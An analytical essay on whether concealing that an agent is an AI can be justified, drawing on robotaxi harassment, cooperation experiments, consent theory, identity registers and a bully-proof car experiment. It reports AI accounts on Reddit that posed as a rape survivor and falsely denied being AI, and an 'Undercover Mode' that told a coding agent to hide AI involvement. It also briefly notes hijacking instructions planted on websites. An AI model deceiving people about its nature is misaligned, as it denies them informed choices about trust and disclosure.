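Concealment could have done little to protect any of these robotaxis. The Denver newspaper Westword described powder-blue electric vans driving around completely empty, and the attacker in Hollywood went straight for the equipment on the roof. To disguise such a car, the company would have to repaint it, build the sensors into the bodywork and put somebody in the driver's seat, which would defeat the purpose of a driverless car.

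Disguising robotaxis as ordinary taxis would not stop every attacker. Someone who attacks a machine out of curiosity has to recognize it first, but a protester or rival driver who is angry with Waymo can order one of its cars through the app and wait for it to arrive. People could also put a cone in front of a car they suspected was a robotaxi to test it, and some of the cars tested this way would have human drivers.

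A mall robot such as Robovie is even harder to pass off as human. Brščić and colleagues could move it, but they couldn't disguise it because it doesn't look like a person.

Without a marker lamp, the privately owned self-driving car in Volvo's 2016 plan would have been hard for a hostile passer-by to tell from any other XC90. The customer in the front seat might also have deterred an attacker. But the vans attacked in Arizona often had a person at the wheel, so a human presence doesn't guarantee protection once people recognize the vehicle.

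Operators can hide that an agent is an AI most completely when it is a phone voice or a chatbot, because it has no roof sensors or empty driver's seat to reveal it, as a driverless taxi does. But harassment does much less harm in these cases, because there is no passenger inside and the operator can end the conversation without stranding anyone.

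## Whether concealment can be justified

Fear of hostile treatment explains why an operator might hide that an agent is an AI, but it does not justify hiding it. For that, the operator needs five premises:

1. Disclosure causes people to treat the agent worse.
2. The loss falls on people, and not only on the operator.
3. People treat the agent worse out of prejudice, and not because the label tells them something relevant.
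4. No honest remedy works as well as concealment.
5. The people affected would accept the practice.

If any of these premises is false, the argument fails, although the operator might have another reason for concealment, such as a criminal investigation. Most of the premises depend on the setting, so the argument could succeed for a program that books restaurant tables but fail for one that comforts the bereaved.

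### Who loses when people treat an agent worse

Disclosure makes people treat some agents worse. It lowered cooperation with bots by about ten percentage points in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, and it eliminated most of a loan-selling bot's sales. In other settings the effect is small or absent, as with the signs on the Cadillac in Maryland and the AI labels on code at Microsoft. Disclosure may sometimes help. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people could find it easier to criticize a product to a bot because they would not have to spare anyone's feelings.

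Talal Rahwan, who led the study, says in *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) that it is an open question which applications have a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency. An operator therefore can't assume that a tradeoff found in someone else's experiment exists in their own application. The obvious way to find out is to tell a random half of the people the agent deals with that it is an AI and compare the results.

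The argument also depends on harm to people. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues think concealment is worth considering only because people gain when they cooperate with machines. In their game, players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58), so prejudiced players often hurt themselves. The researchers do not defend concealment as fairness to machines: "Discrimination towards human groups is a serious problem, discrimination towards machines is not". Anyone who thinks an AI could have interests might disagree, but a passenger stuck in a blocked robotaxi has a complaint either way.

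Many experiments leave it unclear whether anyone loses when a machine receives less money. For *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) examined the instructions of 160 studies. Of these, 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's winnings, and only nine passed the winnings on to a human. In the researchers' own experiment, Americans repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a counterpart. The table shows how often they made the less selfish choice.

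| Counterpart | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human | 29.9% |
| A machine whose earnings went to another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine whose earnings went to its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that kept its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine whose earnings went to nobody | 9.4% |

Participants who did not know where the machine's earnings went treated it much like a machine that kept its earnings. After comparing survey answers, von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form self-serving beliefs about where the money goes. Someone who cheats a customer's AI agent may likewise assume that it has no customer because that belief is convenient.

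Operators conveniently assume that whatever hurts them also hurts the public. A lender loses revenue if its bot sells fewer loans after disclosing that it is an AI, but a customer who hangs up may be no worse off without the loan. The assumption is more convincing when a user depends on the agent, as a deaf diner might depend on a program that phones restaurants for him.

### The comparison with blind auditions

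Concealment is easiest to defend when the hidden fact is irrelevant to the decision. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealment to a practice that many people admire.

In the 1970s and 1980s, most symphony orchestras in the United States began to audition musicians behind a screen, so that the jury could not tell who was playing. The screen served the jury as well as the candidates, because it removed information that might have distracted the jury from the music and so helped it hire the best player. A restaurant that takes phone bookings is in a somewhat similar position. It wants to fill its tables, and a booking for four at seven o'clock is worth the same whether a person or a program makes it.

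In a blind orchestra audition, the jury knows that there is a screen, whereas a restaurant that takes a call from a lifelike AI does not know that anything is hidden. The screen also only hides the musician's identity, while a lifelike voice gives the listener a false one, which can attract prejudices of its own. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found that people show similar gender biases towards AIs as towards humans. An agent that poses as "Emma" may therefore avoid prejudice against machines but face prejudice against women.

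Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also point out that blind hiring makes the process both fairer and more efficient, so no serious conflict of values arises. Concealing a bot, by contrast, improves efficiency but may be disrespectful to the people who deal with it.

The evidence cannot establish their further claim that blind auditions reduced discrimination. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse studied 7,065 musicians in auditions for eight major orchestras. Jonatan Pallesen's critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, quotes their finding that women were about five percentage points more likely than men to be hired in completely blind auditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), replied that the objections were not new and that Goldin and Rouse had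 been quite open about the limits of their data.

Orchestras can reasonably keep their screens despite this uncertainty, because a screen deceives nobody and costs little. An operator who wants to deceive people needs better evidence that the deception will do some good.

### Honest remedies

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' advice to treat the bot as a human made no difference, but other honest remedies have worked better.

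The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests a simple alternative to concealment, which is to tell people who benefits from the machine's earnings. Participants made the unselfish choice 15.4 percentage points less often with a machine they knew nothing about than with a human. When they were told, truthfully, that the machine's earnings would go to another participant, the gap was 5.6 points, nearly two thirds smaller.

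In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) changed the incentives in a repeated game in which nearly 2,000 people could contribute to a common pot. Letting players reward each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, and so did letting them punish each other, but the gap between machines and humans closed only when players could do both. However, a receptionist and a phone bot have no such system, and it would be absurd to build one for a table reservation.

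A better-designed agent may be enough to avoid hostile treatment without concealment. The labelled "fair" agents of Wang and colleagues matched humans, and students who played with them expected more cooperation from other students than did students who played with humans, so the agents seem to have made cooperation the norm. But across all the agents, occasional promise-breaking went with the highest cooperation. Disclosing that an agent is an AI does little for honesty if the operator lets it mislead people about what it will do.

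An honest remedy can be preferable to concealment even if it works slightly less well. Suppose disclosure lowers cooperation by ten points, concealment would recover all ten, and an honest remedy would recover seven. The premise that no honest remedy works as well as concealment would then be true, but few people would think the extra three points justify deception. A stricter and fairer version of the premise would require the operator to show that every honest remedy leaves a serious loss.

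### The consent problem

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with a machine should decide whether it may conceal what it is, because anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. They might agree to concealment if they knew that disclosure would make their dealings with machines go worse and cared enough about the difference to accept being deceived. But a machine cannot ask for their consent during the interaction, because asking would reveal that it is a machine.

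People would therefore have to agree in advance on a policy that lets machines deceive them in some situations. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues leave open whether such a policy would be ethical.

Political philosophers have studied a similar problem with state secrets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses Kant's test, by which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. The police would ruin a surprise raid on the mafia by announcing its date, but they can announce that they carry out surprise raids. *People's right to know and state secrecy* describes Dennis Thompson's condition for justified secrecy, which is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The public should know what kinds of things the state keeps secret, and can then debate whether the state should keep them secret.

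A legislature could apply this to AI agents by announcing that some calls to restaurants come from programs that do not identify themselves. People might then suspect every caller, but the experiments are fairly encouraging. A general notice that a machine might be involved did not lower cooperation in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, and Wang and colleagues' fair agents still matched humans under a similar notice. A public policy of concealment might therefore preserve much of the benefit, at least at first.

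Kant's test can only rule practices out, though, and operators can pass it too easily by describing their practices in general terms. Hardly anyone would object to the principle that companies may withhold a fact for a legitimate purpose, but it is far less clear that they would accept "our agents will give human names when they call elderly customers about their savings". A policy would have to describe the permitted uses specifically enough for people to see what they were accepting.

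According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Luban has suggested that if publicity would defeat a practice, this is a sign of injustice only if people would frustrate the practice at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. If restaurants would hang up on suspected bots because bots often fail to honour bookings, their resistance counts against concealment, but it counts for much less if they would hang up out of contempt for machines. The operator therefore has to determine whether people are prejudiced before determining whether they would accept concealment.

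A majority also cannot consent for everyone else. A receptionist who objects to the policy cannot refuse undisclosed AI calls, because she cannot tell which calls come from an AI. Democracies do impose some deception on people who voted against it, such as undercover policing, but usually for more serious reasons than making phone calls go smoothly.

### The right to know

Someone who knows she is dealing with an AI can decide how much to tell it, how far to trust it and how much sympathy to give it. Concealment takes these decisions away from her, even if the result is good for her. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told el-Showk that he hopes "we default to a right to know in most situations". At a minimum, he wants this right wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He adds that human contact can have benefits that are hard to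 quantify and easy for developers pursuing efficiency to overlook.

Rahwan did not want to take a position on the ethics, but said that a blanket policy might not suit every objective. That view is compatible with Mittelstadt's, because a default allows exceptions. Under Mittelstadt's default, however, the operator would have to show why a particular agent should be exempt.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went much further in an essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes. He called AIs that can pass for real people "counterfeit people", described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", and wanted to outlaw their creation. His comparison with counterfeit money identifies a harm that the five premises leave out, even if his claims are hard to take literally about a program that books haircuts. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged note and spends it again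 loses nothing, but forgery makes everyone warier of real notes. Concealed agents could similarly harm people who never deal with one, by making everyone warier of real people.

Concealment is most likely to harm humans whom others mistake for machines. In the American Trust game, 75% of players repaid a human's cooperation and 34% repaid an AI's. Suppose a quarter of the partners who appear human are AIs, and players who know this repay at the weighted average of the two rates. Then about 65% would repay (0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 34%). A human who moved first and cooperated would earn about 45 points on average, down from 52.5. A concealed AI would also earn about 45, up from 23.8 with a label. The AI would escape much of its penalty by passing some of it on to humans. Dvorak and colleagues' participants did not become warier in this way, but they made a few decisions in an experiment and had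 not spent years discovering that callers were fake.

Concealment by honest companies also makes fraud harder to spot. *Disclosure By Design* lists romance scams and cloned voices among the ways fraudsters already use AI, and warns that people may become constantly suspicious if they can never tell what they are dealing with. If reputable companies such as banks and shops always disclosed their agents, an undisclosed one would be a warning sign. Fraudsters will ignore any duty to disclose, so this benefit depends on people being able to detect at least some undisclosed agents.

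People who think they are talking to a human also rely on habits that mislead them when the speaker is a machine. *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026) observes that we find people more convincing when they speak forcefully, and argues that the resemblance to human conversation activates misleading ideas about AI. Labelling the agent as an AI would not remove these habits, since people shout even at printers, but it would give listeners a reason to resist them.

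### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On the forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments there without disclosing that they were AI-written, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026). Users found out in 2025. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model chose one, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from old posts.

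The accounts claimed to be people rather than just staying silent about being AIs. One said it was a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the comments in the released data contained first-person claims to an identity or experience, and many of these claims were false denials of being an AI.

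The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They said that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). They had checked each comment for harm before it appeared.

This defence resembles the argument for concealment, but it fails because the forum had not accepted the deception. Its rules explicitly banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators wrote that they would have declined if the researchers had asked. There was also an honest alternative. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which deceived nobody, though it could not show how people respond in a live argument.

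After the concealment was discovered, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. The university had formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the university later promised a detailed investigation and that the researchers decided not to publish.

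The forum may have lost more than the researchers did. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, who asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" A real abuse survivor who tells her story there now faces readers who wonder whether she exists. But Gilbert was making a prediction, and the angry reactions do not measure how far trust fell. The invented biographies also make this an extreme case. Users might have been less angry if the bots had argued from published evidence without claiming a personal identity.

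Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that a duty to disclose would be enough alone. Three quarters of the AI comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, and a labelled bot could do so just as often. But a label would have made the invented biographies useless.

### Four hard cases

The first case is an unmarked test car that drives itself along a motorway. Its passengers would certainly suffer if other drivers bullied it, but the road experiments give little reason to think that a sign would make them do so, so the argument from hostility fails here. Concealment would also be hard for the public to accept, since 86% of the British respondents surveyed by Tennant and colleagues wanted it to be clear when a vehicle is driving itself. Distraction is a better reason to leave the car unmarked, given how long the Maryland drivers stared at the signs, but it has nothing to do with hostility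 and would weaken as people got used to the signs.

A crisis-line chatbot is the most sympathetic case for concealment. Suppose a man in despair would end the chat if he knew no human was reading. He would be the one harmed, and he could die. This worry is realistic, because people feel less heard when they believe a message comes from an AI.

The argument fails here because his reaction is not prejudice. He wants somebody to care whether he lives, so it matters whether anybody is there. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for online mental-health peer support, one participant said they would be "very upset" to learn that a reply was AI-generated, and called it "a violation of trust". That aid helps human volunteers to write, so a chatbot posing as a volunteer would presumably seem worse. Discovery in the middle of a crisis could also drive the man away from help. A service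 that fears losing him can offer to bring in a human.

An AI agent may bargain with a human seller on a user's behalf. Companies already use such agents, and Wang and colleagues mention that Walmart's close deals with suppliers in days instead of weeks or months. There is some evidence that an agent labelled as an AI would get worse deals, which would harm the user who pays too much. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* reviews earlier findings that people lie and cheat more when they think they are dealing with a machine, and offer machines less when negotiating to form a team.

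But the premise that no honest remedy works is weak here. The agent can say that it is an AI and that Mrs Jones will pay the bill. In von Schenk and colleagues' study, this kind of information closed most of the gap. The seller also has no reason to accept concealment. If hiding the AI saves Mrs Jones £50 on a used car, he loses £50. Concealment benefits both sides only when it allows a deal that prejudice would have prevented.

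The last case is an AI that contributes code to a public project under a human name, as Repairnator did in 2018. A source code leak in 2026 revealed a more recent example, the "Undercover Mode" in internal versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to finisky, in *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the mode removed every trace of AI involvement from contributions that Anthropic's employees made to public projects. In an online discussion with d4rkp4ttern, mzajc quoted an instruction never to include "any mention that you are an AI".

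Trend Micro describes the mode as a way to avoid leaking internal information, such as model codenames, so fear of discrimination does not seem to have been the motive. Protecting such information does not require concealing the AI, because a program can leave out a codename and still add the words "written with AI".

If an employee reviews the code and takes responsibility for it under her own name, the maintainer is dealing with her, and the AI is a tool. The hard case is an agent that works alone. Maintainers may well be slower to accept its code if they know it is an AI, but they have a practical reason, since there may be nobody to take responsibility for the code afterwards. Their caution is not prejudice, so the argument fails here, as it does on the crisis line.

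## Compromises between disclosure and concealment

An operator who can't justify full concealment might still limit disclosure by telling only the authorities, waiting until somebody asks, or announcing that some agents are AIs without saying which. Lawmakers could instead require full disclosure and protect labelled agents in other ways. Useful criteria for comparing these options are who learns that the agent is an AI, which kind of hostile treatment the option would reduce, what evidence supports that, and whether current law allows it for a chatbot and for a car.

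### Registers that only authorities can read

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, in which somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to an AI agent or its actions. The link does not have to be public, just as the police can look up a car's owner from its number plate but a passer-by cannot. A trusted intermediary could hold the link and release it for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible for the agent.

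*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, along with information that others might want before dealing with it. If a company runs a thousand copies of one phone bot for a thousand customers, an ID for the underlying model would not show which copy had broken a promise.

If only the authorities can read the register, a receptionist who takes the agent's call still thinks it is human. The operator keeps whatever protection concealment gives against exploitation, discrimination and harassment. That protection could be considerable for software, since Dvorak and colleagues' participants treated undisclosed decisions by ChatGPT like human ones. It is probably small for cars, because the signs in Maryland changed drivers' behaviour so little.

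The receptionist could fairly complain that the register does nothing for her until something goes wrong. She can't decide how far to trust the caller because she doesn't know what it is. Supporters can reply that people often want a label because they want somebody to answer for the agent, as software maintainers do when a bot sends them code, and a register would identify that person. But a register doesn't help someone decide whether to confide in a voice on the phone, and it doesn't satisfy the EU's rule for chatbots, which requires telling the people who interact with them. It would be enough for a self-driving car in most countries, though not in Japan or Shenzhen.

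Registers also create new risks. Chan and colleagues warn that if records of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could use its ID to find valuable targets. They could learn which websites the agent often visits and plant instructions there that hijack it.

Most of these compromises are still only proposals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's proposal, modelled on company law, for several tiers of registration. The lowest tier would give each agent a unique identifier. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that the United States had no federal legislation on the subject, and that no technical standard covered the whole process by which people delegate tasks to agents. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to judge whether such schemes would work at scale.

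### Identifiers that websites can read

Agents that use websites are closer to having a common identifier. Browsers and bots have long sent sites a line of text, the user-agent string, that names the software, but anyone can copy another program's string. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a replacement that is harder to fake:

1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address that it controls.
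2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

When an agent signs its requests, a website can tell that it is dealing with the same party as before, but not who operates the agent or whether the operator is honest. Agents can choose whether to sign, and websites can choose whether to admit, slow down or block them. An agent with a bad reputation can drop its address and start again with a new one. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, approved *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) as a working draft on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF's history of the document.

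*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined public documentation for 30 agents and found no default practice of disclosing that they are AI for 21 of them. Seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that sites could check, while six presented themselves as the Chrome browser on an ordinary connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The researchers did not test the agents, so some may disclose more than their documentation shows.

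Signing has since spread, and in one case this disclosure gets agents better treatment. The security vendor CHEQ reports that Google started signing its bots' requests in June 2026, and that Shopify, which hosts online shops, announced in May that it signs its bots' requests so that they qualify for higher rate limits and certain actions.

Disclosure can also get an agent blocked. Before Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and Perplexity published a response titled "Bullying is Not Innovation".

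A district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken the federal anti-hacking statute. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision and complained that large companies too often use that statute to bully newcomers.

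The court did not give agents a right to conceal what they are. Ropes & Gray point out that the ruling depended on how Comet was built, and that Amazon can still enforce restrictions through its terms of service. It is unclear whether Amazon was discriminating in the sense used here. A shop that refuses an assistant's order when it would take the same order from a person treats the assistant worse for being an AI, but it may have practical reasons, such as security.

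A machine-readable identifier is a poor defence against discrimination by businesses, because businesses are the ones that read it. Its supporters can answer that it lets a site block one badly behaved agent instead of all agents. Using an identifier is lawful almost everywhere, but people never see it, so it does not replace a notice to them.

### Hiding the owner of an agent

China's national identity system for agents makes a different compromise, in which businesses learn that they are dealing with an agent but not whose it is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people from the organizations that built the system, describes how it works. A user first proves his identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which checks his face. The service then sends a reference number, without his name, to the State Information Center,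 a separate public body. The center links that number to his agent and gives the agent a credential, which proves to a business that the agent belongs to a verified person.

To trace the agent, a legal authority has to get the reference number from the center and then have the ministry match it to a name, so neither body can identify the owner alone. He et al. acknowledge that this protection is procedural, and that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone. They also say that sub-agents that an agent creates to help with its work can share its key, so a trace may lead to the whole group without showing which one acted.

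The scheme was voluntary and due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* that in June China had also released its first national standards for connecting agents, which cover identity codes.

This arrangement would suit an owner who fears what companies will do with his name. It doesn't help an agent that people treat badly because it is an AI, since that is the one fact the credential reveals. It might still reduce exploitation a little. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people were less selfish towards a machine when they knew that another participant would get its earnings. A credential could at least assure people that a real person or company is behind the agent.

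### Telling people on request or afterwards

Under Utah's general rule, a business doesn't have to disclose that its chatbot is an AI unless a customer clearly asks. This keeps most of the benefit of concealment, because most people will not ask. Any version of the rule has to ban false denial, because otherwise customers who ask could not trust the answer.

Requiring an AI to identify itself only when asked helps people who already suspect it, but the people it has completely fooled most need the truth and are the least likely to ask. A lawmaker could limit this rule to short, low-stakes exchanges, such as booking a table, and require notice at the start wherever the person might disclose something private or make an important decision. Utah roughly does this with its stricter rule for high-risk interactions in licensed occupations.

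An operator can also tell people afterwards. In the loan-sales experiment, Luo and colleagues found that telling customers late hurt sales less than telling them at the start. But by then the customer has relied on a false belief, and she may trust the company less than if she had been told at the start. Late notice makes more sense as a supplement to early notice. A restaurant that learns from a confirmation message that an AI made the booking can at least complain or refuse the next one. The EU requires notice by the first interaction, so late notice cannot be the only disclosure there.

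Neither version suits cars, because drivers cannot ask whether a car in the next lane is driving itself. The nearest equivalent is a duty to tell the police and anyone involved in a collision whether the system was driving. This disclosure would not encourage bullying, since it comes after the collision.

### A general notice

A city could put up signs on its main roads saying that some cars in the area drive themselves, without marking the cars. Drivers would know that they share the road with self-driving cars but not which cars those are. A driver who wants to bully a self-driving car would have trouble finding one, provided it looks and drives like the rest.

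A similar notice did not lower cooperation in Dvorak and colleagues' laboratory experiment, which is encouraging for chatbots. Drivers in TRL's simulator accepted slightly smaller gaps when most of the traffic was automated, which is a small reason for caution on the road. A notice that made self-driving cars seem common might make people bolder with everyone, including human drivers.

A pedestrian might also object that she can't tell from the sign whether the man waving her across is driving. She could learn to wait until any car has stopped, which is sensible with human drivers too. But then every pedestrian would have to be more careful so that a few cars can stay hidden, which a lamp would avoid.

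A general notice has one advantage over silence, because it lets people object before the cars arrive. This partly answers the problem of consent, since residents can debate a policy they know about even if they cannot recognize each car. Where no law requires marking, a city could issue one now. A general notice would not be enough for chatbots in the EU, because the European Commission rejects a general statement that a website's services use AI.

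### Temporary exemptions for tests

Some facts about AI labels can be learned only by comparing labelled agents with unlabelled ones, so a regulator might let an operator conceal that an agent is an AI for a fixed period in return for evidence. The operator would have to tell the authorities everything from the start, publish what it plans to measure, report incidents during the test, and give the public a full account afterwards.

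Researchers did something similar in several of the experiments on cooperation. A public test is harder to defend, because people on a street have not volunteered. The Zurich researchers on Reddit also told the forum's moderators afterwards, but this did not make up for ignoring the forum's rules. Companies might also treat an exemption as permanent and keep asking for extensions.

Because of those dangers, any exemption should have conditions that the Zurich experiment lacked. A public body with no stake in the result should approve the test in advance, the exemption should expire automatically, and agents should never claim to be human. The case for an exemption is also stronger where the law would not otherwise require the agent to be labeled. For example, if a city in a country with no marking rule leaves half of its test cars unmarked for six months, the operator is doing nothing to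 people that it could not already do legally.

Running such a test with a commercial chatbot in the EU would require a change in the law, because the AI Act's exclusion for testing does not cover tests on the public. A regulator in Utah would have less need to grant an exemption, since many chatbots there already have to disclose that they are AI only when asked.

### Penalties for obstructing machines

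Lawmakers who prefer full disclosure can try to deter people from abusing it. In Denver, prosecutors saw no crime when people egged Waymo's cars because they saw no damage. A legislature could make it an offence to trap or block a vehicle on purpose, even without damage. Everyone would still know which cars drive themselves, and the offence would cover harassment and perhaps drivers who brake in front of a car for fun. It would do little about ordinary cutting in, which is too common and too hard to prove.

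No study seems to have tested whether penalties of this kind reduce attacks on robotaxis. The closest evidence comes from Makovi and colleagues' game, where letting players punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but not to the level for humans. A fine also deters only people who expect the police to catch them. Robotaxis carry many cameras, which should help, but in San Francisco a passenger who was in the car during an attack could not get Waymo's video of it.

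Many people will dislike a special offence to protect a technology company's property. It could be used against protesters, such as the activists who put cones on robotaxis before a vote on their expansion. Regulators are also under pressure to protect the public from the cars. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports a new state rule that penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

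A better offence would protect people regardless of who or what is driving. Being deliberately trapped is as frightening for a passenger in an ordinary taxi as in a driverless one, so the same penalty could apply to both. The law could also require operators to give passengers the recordings of any attack on them. An empty car would get less protection, which seems right because delaying it does less harm.

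There is little reason to extend such penalties to chatbots. The law should not fine people for swearing at software, and an operator can end the conversation if a customer insults its chatbot.

### An agent that punishes exploitation

An agent labelled as an AI may need less protection if people gain nothing by exploiting it. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in an online driving game. A human and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The one that started closer had the right of way. On each turn, either could move forward, stay put or reverse.

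Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross. Each played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. The researchers counted it as bullying if a participant forced the car to back off the bridge when it had the right of way and then finished first, or blocked it until the round ended after 26 seconds.

The control group faced a car that was always cautious. If it started farther from the bridge than the human, it waited. If it started closer, it drove onto the bridge but reversed whenever the human came at it.

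For the other group, the researchers needed a car that could punish bullying without crashing or blocking the bridge forever. They borrowed an idea from game theory named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses whatever response pays best. The car was the leader. Its punishment was the policy π that solves this problem:

maximize V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_human(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

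Here V_car and V_human are the two players' expected rewards, M(π) is the human's best response to the policy, and θ is a cap on what the human can earn. The policy maximizes the car's expected reward while ensuring that even a human who plays the best response earns no more than θ. Without a cap, the car's best policy is to bully the human by always crossing first. Cooper and colleagues set the cap at two cents, which made the car drive onto the bridge and block it for 18 seconds before moving on.

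The car began each game by following the right-of-way rules and punished only participants who bullied it. It punished them in the next round, and if they then behaved, it went back to cooperating. It honked while being bullied and throughout a punishment round, because people in early trials had not understood why it was blocking them.

Bullying this car was unprofitable. In the simplified game that the researchers used for their calculations, a human who crossed first earned about 12 cents, and one who waited for the car earned about 10. Bullying therefore gained a participant about two cents but cost her at least eight in the next round, when she could earn only two.

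The control group had 18 participants and the experimental group 37, all recruited online in the United States. Two people in the control group and six in the experimental group never bullied the car, so they had no chance to see it retaliate. All 16 remaining control participants bullied it more than once, compared with 17 of the remaining 31 (55%) in the experimental group. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0016). One participant wrote that it took a single punishment to realize that "anything I gained by doing that was quickly lost".

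Participants did not resent the punishing car much, and 85% called its behaviour fair, compared with 91% for the cautious car. They were also more likely to call their own driving fair (73%, compared with 32% in the control group).

The experiment measured how people treat a timid opponent, not the effect of an AI label, because it did not vary what they were told about the car. The groups were also small, and the punishing car honked differently from the cautious one, so the horn itself may have had some effect.

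### Why a real car can't simply copy the game

In the game, the bully met the same car again a moment later, but on a city street a driver may not see that car again for months. A company could have all its cars share the number plates of drivers who had pushed in, but that would mean tracking the public, and the company might punish the wrong person, such as a bully's daughter who had borrowed his car.

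The experiment also had no traffic behind the virtual cars. A real car that blocked a road for 18 seconds would hold up its own passengers, everyone behind it and possibly an ambulance. Some drivers would get out and confront it. Others would not understand what they had done wrong. Even the participants, who had nothing else to watch, needed the horn to make sense of the blocking.

The calculation would also become much harder. Cooper and colleagues reduced the bridge to 16 possible arrangements of two cars that took turns to move, and the tree of possible games still had more than 2.6 million branching points and endings. Real drivers move at the same time and sometimes do unexpected things. Either complication makes computing the best policy NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. The researchers also left open how such a policy should work alongside a production car's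 safety systems.

Engineers can still use part of the idea by designing a car that doesn't reward drivers for pushing in but doesn't retaliate either. For example, it could move off promptly when it has the right of way, or edge forward at a junction when others keep going out of turn. Reddy and colleagues' results suggest that drivers would leave more room for a recognizable car with a reputation for driving more firmly.

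A firm car will sometimes meet someone who has misjudged a gap and is not trying to exploit anyone, so it must still brake for anyone it would otherwise hit. It can be firm only earlier, while both sides still have room to stop. A determined bully can still win by accepting the risk of a collision, but a driver who only hopes that the car will give up first will have less reason to try.

Chatbots can be firm at much less risk. A purchasing agent can walk away from a seller who breaks a promise, and participants in Anwar and Georgalos's study cooperated at high rates with a GPT-5.2 that was labelled as an AI and punished defection. But an agent that deals with each person only once can't threaten to respond in these ways.

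### The options side by side

The table compares the options. Its legal columns cover an ordinary commercial chatbot and an approved self-driving car.

| Option | Who learns the truth | Hostile treatment it may reduce | Evidence | Legal for a chatbot? | Legal for a car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register | Authorities | All kinds, as far as concealment works | Good for short games, weak for roads | Not enough in the EU | Yes, except where marking is compulsory |
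| Signed web requests | Websites | None directly, and some sites may block the agent | Early adoption only | Yes, but people still need a notice in the EU | Not applicable |
| On request or afterwards | People who ask, or everyone later | Mainly exploitation and discrimination | One sales experiment on timing | Often in Utah, not in the EU | Only useful after a collision |
| General notice | Everyone, but not about each agent | Mainly exploitation | Two cooperation experiments | Not enough in the EU | Yes, except where marking is compulsory |
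| Temporary test exemption | Authorities first, the public later | All kinds during the test | None yet, since its purpose is to produce some | Needs a change in EU law | Yes, unless marking is compulsory |
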